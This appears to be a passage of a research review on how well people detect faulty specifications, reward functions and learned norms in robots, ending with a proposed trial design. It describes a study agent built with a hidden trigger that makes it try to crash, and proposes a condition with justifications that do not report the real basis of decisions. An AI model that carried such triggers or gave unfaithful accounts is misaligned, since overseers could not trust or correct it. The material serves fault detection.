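Siu and colleagues tested whether people can tell a good specification from a bad one. Their 62 participants, most of them not very familiar with formal methods, looked at games of capture the flag on a grid. Each game came with a specification in signal temporal logic that limited what the blue team could do. Participants had to decide whether blue would win on every plan that the specification allowed. They could call the specification valid, invalid because no plan could satisfy it, or invalid because it allowed a losing plan. Each person judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60 and earned extra money for every correct answer.

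Participants got 45% right on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

The participants had a milder form of that habit. They were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about specifications that let blue lose, and the differences between right and wrong answers were large in both cases (0.82 and 1.12 standard deviations). Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. An owner could make the same mistake with "never put anything down" by picturing an ordinary trip on which the robot buys whatever it picks up and concluding that the norm is fine. The researchers also found signs of this bias when they reanalysed Greenman and colleagues' data from students of LTL.

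Participants saw each specification as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. They preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Participants who were more familiar with formal methods scored slightly better (a rank correlation of 0.28). But even the 13 people who knew the subject best were highly confident in their answers, whether those answers were right or wrong.

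Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tested whether people judge specifications better when they have to work out examples. They recruited 55 people for a similar game, in which a blue player had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming next to a red player. Everyone judged ten specifications as valid or invalid. A control group just gave answers, while two other groups had to build trajectories first. They had to supply three winning trajectories that satisfied the specification before answering "valid", but only one losing trajectory that satisfied it before answering "invalid". One of these groups also got automatic feedback on whether each trajectory satisfied the specification.

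The control group got 62% right, the group that built examples without feedback 66%, and the group with feedback 67%. These differences were not significant, although building examples took people from 20 minutes to between 36 and 40. (The paper prints an F of 0.0804 with a p-value of 0.453. An F of 0.804 would fit that p-value, so the decimal point has probably slipped.)

The examples could even mislead people. In the group without feedback, people who wrongly approved a bad specification were more likely to have built trajectories that satisfied it than people who rightly rejected one. A specification that allows three winning trajectories may still allow blue to lose. One participant found a better method by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. The same method would work on learned norms. An owner who tries to imagine the most absurd thing the robot might have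 to do to obey "never put anything down" will soon think of it buying the wrong watch.

Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could look for such edge cases and show them to people. Whenever a robot cites a learned norm, it could do this by also describing the most awkward trip it would have to make to follow that norm.

### Why 45% and 65% can't be compared

Over all three groups, participants in the second study were right 65% of the time. It would be easy to conclude that people did much better than the 45% in the first study, but the first study had three possible answers and the second had two. Suppose that people either know the answer or guess evenly among k options. The share who know is then

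(accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

This gives 17.5% for the first study and 30% for the second, so the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 12.5. The correction is rough, since participants in the first study favoured "valid" rather than guessing evenly.

The second study also had longer specifications, with 43 to 97 symbols against 17 to 49 in the first, but it showed them with words such as "always" in place of logical symbols. Its researchers excluded eight people whom they judged afterwards to have given up, for instance because they had spent less than a minute on each question. In the first study, a person who saw that a specification was invalid but gave the wrong reason got no credit.

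The bias towards approval did not clearly reappear in the second study, where people were about as accurate on invalid specifications as on valid ones. In two of the three groups, approving a specification took more work than rejecting it, which may have reduced the bias.

Both tasks were harder in one respect than reading a justification, because participants had to consider everything a specification allowed. A justification concerns one trip and usually one or two norms, in a setting the owner knows. But the researchers told participants exactly what counted as winning, an advantage that owners lack.

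### Searching for faults in behaviour

People can also look for faults by watching the agent. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) describes a tool that searches recordings of an agent for clips the user specifies. The user chooses from menus how a clip should start and end and what should happen in between. The tool turns these choices into an LTL formula over finite trajectories and finds the clips that satisfy it. For a simulated car on a four-lane road, a user might ask for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4.

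In a first study, 38 people recruited online matched such queries to clips and to descriptions in English, with four options for each question. On four of the six questions, about 90% answered correctly. In nearly all the mistakes, people either mixed up which car was behind which or ignored the condition on the middle of the clip. So people without training can use a small part of temporal logic if menus hide the notation, at least to describe something they want to see.

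The second study is more relevant to mistaken norms. The researchers built a car that drove normally until it was in lane 2 with another car directly below it on the screen, and from then on tried to crash. Thirteen graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning had to identify the trigger. Eight used ASQ-IT, and the other five watched clips that an existing program had selected as important. All thirteen first saw two clips of the fault and suggested triggers, then used their tool to test them. An answer scored 0 if it was unrelated, 1 if it was partly right, 2 if it included the exact trigger among several suggestions, and 3 if it gave only the exact trigger.

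| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | Selected clips (5 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score for first suggestions | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average final score | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Named the exact trigger at the end | 4 | 1 |
| Revised their first suggestion | 6 | 1 |

The samples are too small to support the clear advantage that Amitai and colleagues see for their tool. If the tools were equally good, a difference at least as large as four in eight against one in five would arise more than half the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.56). The comparison group also started ahead, so it had less room to improve. Everyone had to settle on a single answer at the end, so anyone who started with a 2 had to move up or down.

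The students' behavior is more informative than their scores. One student using ASQ-IT suspected the right trigger, then searched for clips in which the car was above another car in a different lane to see whether it would still crash. The students given selected clips couldn't do this, and one complained that more videos wouldn't help "because I need to refute". The "suppose" move in the Tufts dialogue system gives owners similar control by letting them ask what the robot would have done under other norms.

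The study has two further limits as evidence about norms. ASQ-IT shows what an agent does but not why, so it can't reveal a mistaken norm that has not yet changed the agent's behaviour. The students also knew that the car was faulty and what it did wrong, so the study didn't test whether they would raise a false alarm about a car that worked.

### Correcting what a robot has learned

Some robots learn from people by inferring a reward function, which gives behaviour a numerical score. The score is often a weighted sum of features such as the distance to a laptop. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) divides explanations of these functions into those that list the features and their weights and those that show example behaviour. An agent with explicit norms can likewise either state its norms or show example trips.

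Lists of features and weights are hard to judge without help. In an experiment reported in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), people who saw only the reward functions picked the better one 65% of the time, and 55% of participants did no better than random choice. When they also saw a computed score for how well each function was aligned, they were right 93% of the time, and 95% when a visual display was added. A comparable aid for norms would replay trips that the owner has already judged and count how many of those judgments the norms reproduce.

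In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) measured what a robot arm learned from people's corrections. Twelve people taught it to carry a mug across a table by guiding the arm by hand. It was supposed to keep the mug upright and close to the table, and to stay away from a laptop and from people, but it had learned one of these aims badly. Each participant tried three versions, in which the robot named the feature it was unsure of, showed its current behaviour, or gave no guidance before asking for new demonstrations.

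The researchers then retrained the robot with the corrections and measured how much its preferred trajectories improved, on a scale where 1 is the whole range from the worst to the best trajectory. Naming the feature improved them by 0.021, while showing the behaviour made them worse by 0.016 and giving no guidance made them worse by 0.018.

The gain also depended on the learning algorithm. When the robot named a feature, the algorithm assumed that the new demonstrations were mainly about that feature and weighted them accordingly. Without this weighting, the same people's demonstrations made the robot worse by 0.017. When all three versions used the weighting, the differences between them were no longer significant. The explanation helped because it identified the subject of the correction for both the person and the algorithm. A dispute that names a norm should help a repair algorithm in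 the same way.

People who had only watched the robot often misidentified what it had got wrong, but five participants preferred watching and five preferred the explanation. Reported effort was also about the same for both, so these ratings alone would not have shown the difference between the two methods.

The robot's explanation in this study was always correct, which is a generous assumption. Merker and colleagues propose finding a neglected feature by measuring how much each feature varies across the original demonstrations. People who care about keeping the mug upright keep it upright every time, while a feature they neglect varies widely. This method would not detect that "never put anything down" is a mistaken norm. None of the shoppers put anything down, so the method would treat this lack of variation as evidence that they were all taking care not to. If the robot can't identify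 which of its norms is mistaken, the owner has to find it among norms that the robot cites with equal confidence.

### Errors in reasoning and errors in norms

Better presentation can help people find mistakes in an argument. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 students checked a language model's solutions to school maths problems. The solutions contained planted errors of nine known kinds. Students who read ordinary text judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly. Those who used an interactive diagram of the steps judged 85.6% correctly, and students using two other interactive formats scored in between.

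However, nine of the ten solutions that each student saw were wrong, so a student who always answered "wrong" would have scored 90% and beaten every group. Zhou and colleagues explain that a balanced test would have needed 18 problems, which they thought would tire people. The diagram might have just made students more suspicious, but this is less likely because students also had to say which step was wrong, and their success rose from 66.1% with text to 85.2% with the diagram. The paper gives the same test statistic for accuracy, for locating the error and for response time, so at least two of the three are probably misprints.

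These errors were all in the solution, where a careful reader could find them by checking each step. A justification based on a mistaken norm, such as the robot's reason for buying the wrong watch, may contain no faulty step. To find the mistake, the owner has to compare the norm with what people demand, and a clearer display of the robot's reasoning may not help with that.

Ye and Yin (2026), in *Feedback Makes Perfect*, studied people checking rules against their own intentions. A participant wrote a requirement in English, and a language model translated it into a formula in signal temporal logic. The system then restated the formula in English, and the participant either accepted it or explained what was wrong. For example, a participant might ask for a blind to "remain closed" for five minutes, then read in the restatement that it would be closed "at some point" in that time. The 40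 requirements and seven models made 280 sessions, and participants accepted a formula in 202 of them.

Acceptance doesn't prove that a formula was right. Ye and Yin report no expert check of the 202 formulas that participants accepted. Experts did check 634 formulas that a program had accepted, and confirmed 629 of them.

In another of their experiments, they made the automatic judge wrongly accept bad formulas 10% of the time. With a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, the share of requirements ending in acceptance reached 92.0%, but the share ending with a correct formula fell from 76.0% to 62.5%. An owner who tends to approve would have the same effect. Disputes would end quickly and the robot would appear to have good norms, but more of those norms would be wrong.

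Accuracy also depended on the content of the complaint. It was 50.0% instead of 76.0% when the system told the same model only that its formula was wrong and that it should try again.

### What the experiments leave out

| Study | What people examined | What they had to do | What happened to corrections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Siu and colleagues | A specification | Judge whether it was valid | None made |
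| Hurley and colleagues | A specification, with their own examples in two groups | Judge whether it was valid | None made |
| Amitai and colleagues | Clips of behaviour | Find the trigger of a known fault | None made |
| Merker and colleagues | A named feature, the robot's behaviour or neither | Give new demonstrations | The robot relearned its reward |
| Zhou and colleagues | A worked solution | Find the wrong step | None made |
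| Ye and Yin | A restated formula | Accept or correct it | The model revised the formula |

None of these experiments had people read an agent's justification of a single decision based on learned norms and dispute a norm, and then measured whether the repair improved the agent. The 2019 shopping-robot study did use justifications of single decisions, but its norms were sound and its participants only rated the answers.

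Ratings would be a poor substitute for such a trial. Hurley and colleagues cite a 2023 review of experiments on explainable AI, which found that people performed extremely poorly even when they reported more understanding and trust. They also cite work in which people relied on an AI system's advice more appropriately when they were made to engage with it, although they liked the experience less.

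### A trial of the whole sequence

A suitable trial would give people a shopping robot with some sound norms and some faulty ones, and let them dispute whatever they think is wrong. The researchers would plant the faults themselves so that they know which norms are faulty. They would also include cases in which the norms are sound but the robot's decision looks bad.

| What the researchers plant | Example | What a person who sees only the behaviour could notice |
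| --- | --- | --- |
| A spurious norm | "Never put anything down" | Nothing, until the robot picks up the wrong item |
| A missing exception | The robot stays out of the staff aisle even when an assistant asks it in | The refusal, but not its cause |
| A wrong weight | The robot enters the aisle for two packets of tea | The visit, but not which weight led to it |
| A sound norm and an outdated map | The robot enters the aisle for tea that is also by the till | The same kind of visit, though the norms are fine |
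| A sound norm with an annoying result | The robot comes home without the tea, because it would have had to steal it | The missing tea |

Justifications ought to help most when a decision is right for the wrong reason, as some of the robot's decisions probably are. Suppose the robot picks up the more expensive of two watches and buys it. The owner is happy with either watch, so has no complaint. But if the owner asks why the robot didn't put the watch back and take the cheaper one, it will answer that it must not put anything down.

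The researchers also have to decide what counts as a mistaken norm. They could show each norm, with a few shopping trips it would require, to a separate group of shoppers. They would count a norm as mistaken if nine in ten of these shoppers rejected it, and as sound if nine in ten accepted it. This follows the idea that a norm is something enough people in a community demand. It would also keep the researchers from testing people against the researchers' own opinions.

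Four groups would be enough:

- Behaviour only. These people watch the trips and can dispute anything they like.
- Behaviour and a list of the robot's norms in English. They show whether people need justifications at all, or only need to see the norms.
- Behaviour and faithful justifications, with follow-up questions.
- Behaviour and justifications that sound sensible but don't report what determined the decision. They show how much faithfulness matters for finding faults. The researchers should tell them about this afterwards.

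Everyone should have the same amount of time and, as far as possible, the same amount to read. Otherwise the trial would repeat a weakness of the 2019 study, in which the group with the best ratings also had more to read.

#### Hits and false alarms

Accuracy alone would be misleading. The hit rate is the share of faulty norms that people dispute, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound norms that they dispute. The table gives invented results for four groups of people and the accuracy each group would have in two tests.

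| Group | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy if half the norms are faulty | Accuracy if one norm in 20 is faulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sees behaviour only | 60% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Reads reassuring justifications | 30% | 10% | 60% | 87% |
| Reads useful justifications | 80% | 10% | 85% | 89.5% |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 50% | 95% |

The first two groups have the same accuracy in the balanced test, although the reassuring justifications halve the number of faults people find. If only one norm in 20 is faulty, as may be true of a fairly good robot, the people who approve everything have the highest accuracy but find no faults.

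The trial should report both rates, because combining them into one number can hide how many faults a group misses. The measure d′, which Basta and colleagues used to test whether language models could tell right objections from wrong ones, is 0.51 for the group that sees only behaviour and 0.76 for the group with reassuring justifications. The second group is more discerning but still misses more faults. Which group is better depends on whether a missed fault or a needless dispute does more harm.

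A person can also dispute a faulty norm for the wrong reason. To check for this, the researchers could ask participants which of four norms the decision was based on. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) describes a similar test, in which 20 people saw examples of behaviour and chose the objective that best described them. A language model wrote the three wrong options from the same examples to make the options plausible.

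#### The repaired norms

The final measure should be how good the robot's norms are after the repairs. Suppose the robot's faulty norms lead it to make the wrong decision on 20 of 100 test trips. One person finds a fault, and repairing it corrects 8 of those decisions, leaving 12 wrong. Another person finds the same fault but also disputes a sound norm, and changing that norm makes 15 correct decisions wrong. The robot now makes 27 wrong decisions, more than before the repairs, even though both people found the same number of faults.

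The test trips should include ordinary shopping trips, so that a rare mistake counts for less than a common one. But on many ordinary trips, the repaired norms and the sound ones would produce the same result. Roy and Huang's method for learning formulas could supply more revealing trips, because it finds trajectories on which two formulas disagree. In their delivery example, one such trajectory contains two pickups followed by one delivery, which a person writing tests by hand might not think of.

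The researchers should put every dispute through the same repair procedure. An expert who sees only what the participant said could then make a second repair by hand. If the expert's version is much better, the participant found the fault but the procedure failed to use what they said. Without this comparison, the researchers could credit the justifications with a gain that came from the algorithm, as they easily could have in the robot-arm study.

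The trial would have to be much larger than most of those described so far. If people who see only behaviour find a given fault half the time and justifications raise this to 65%, the researchers would need about 170 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with one faulty norm per person. Testing each person on several norms would reduce that number, but not proportionally, because one person's answers tend to be similar. Even detecting a rise from 20% to 50%, the difference between the two groups in the ASQ-IT study, would take just under 40 people per group.
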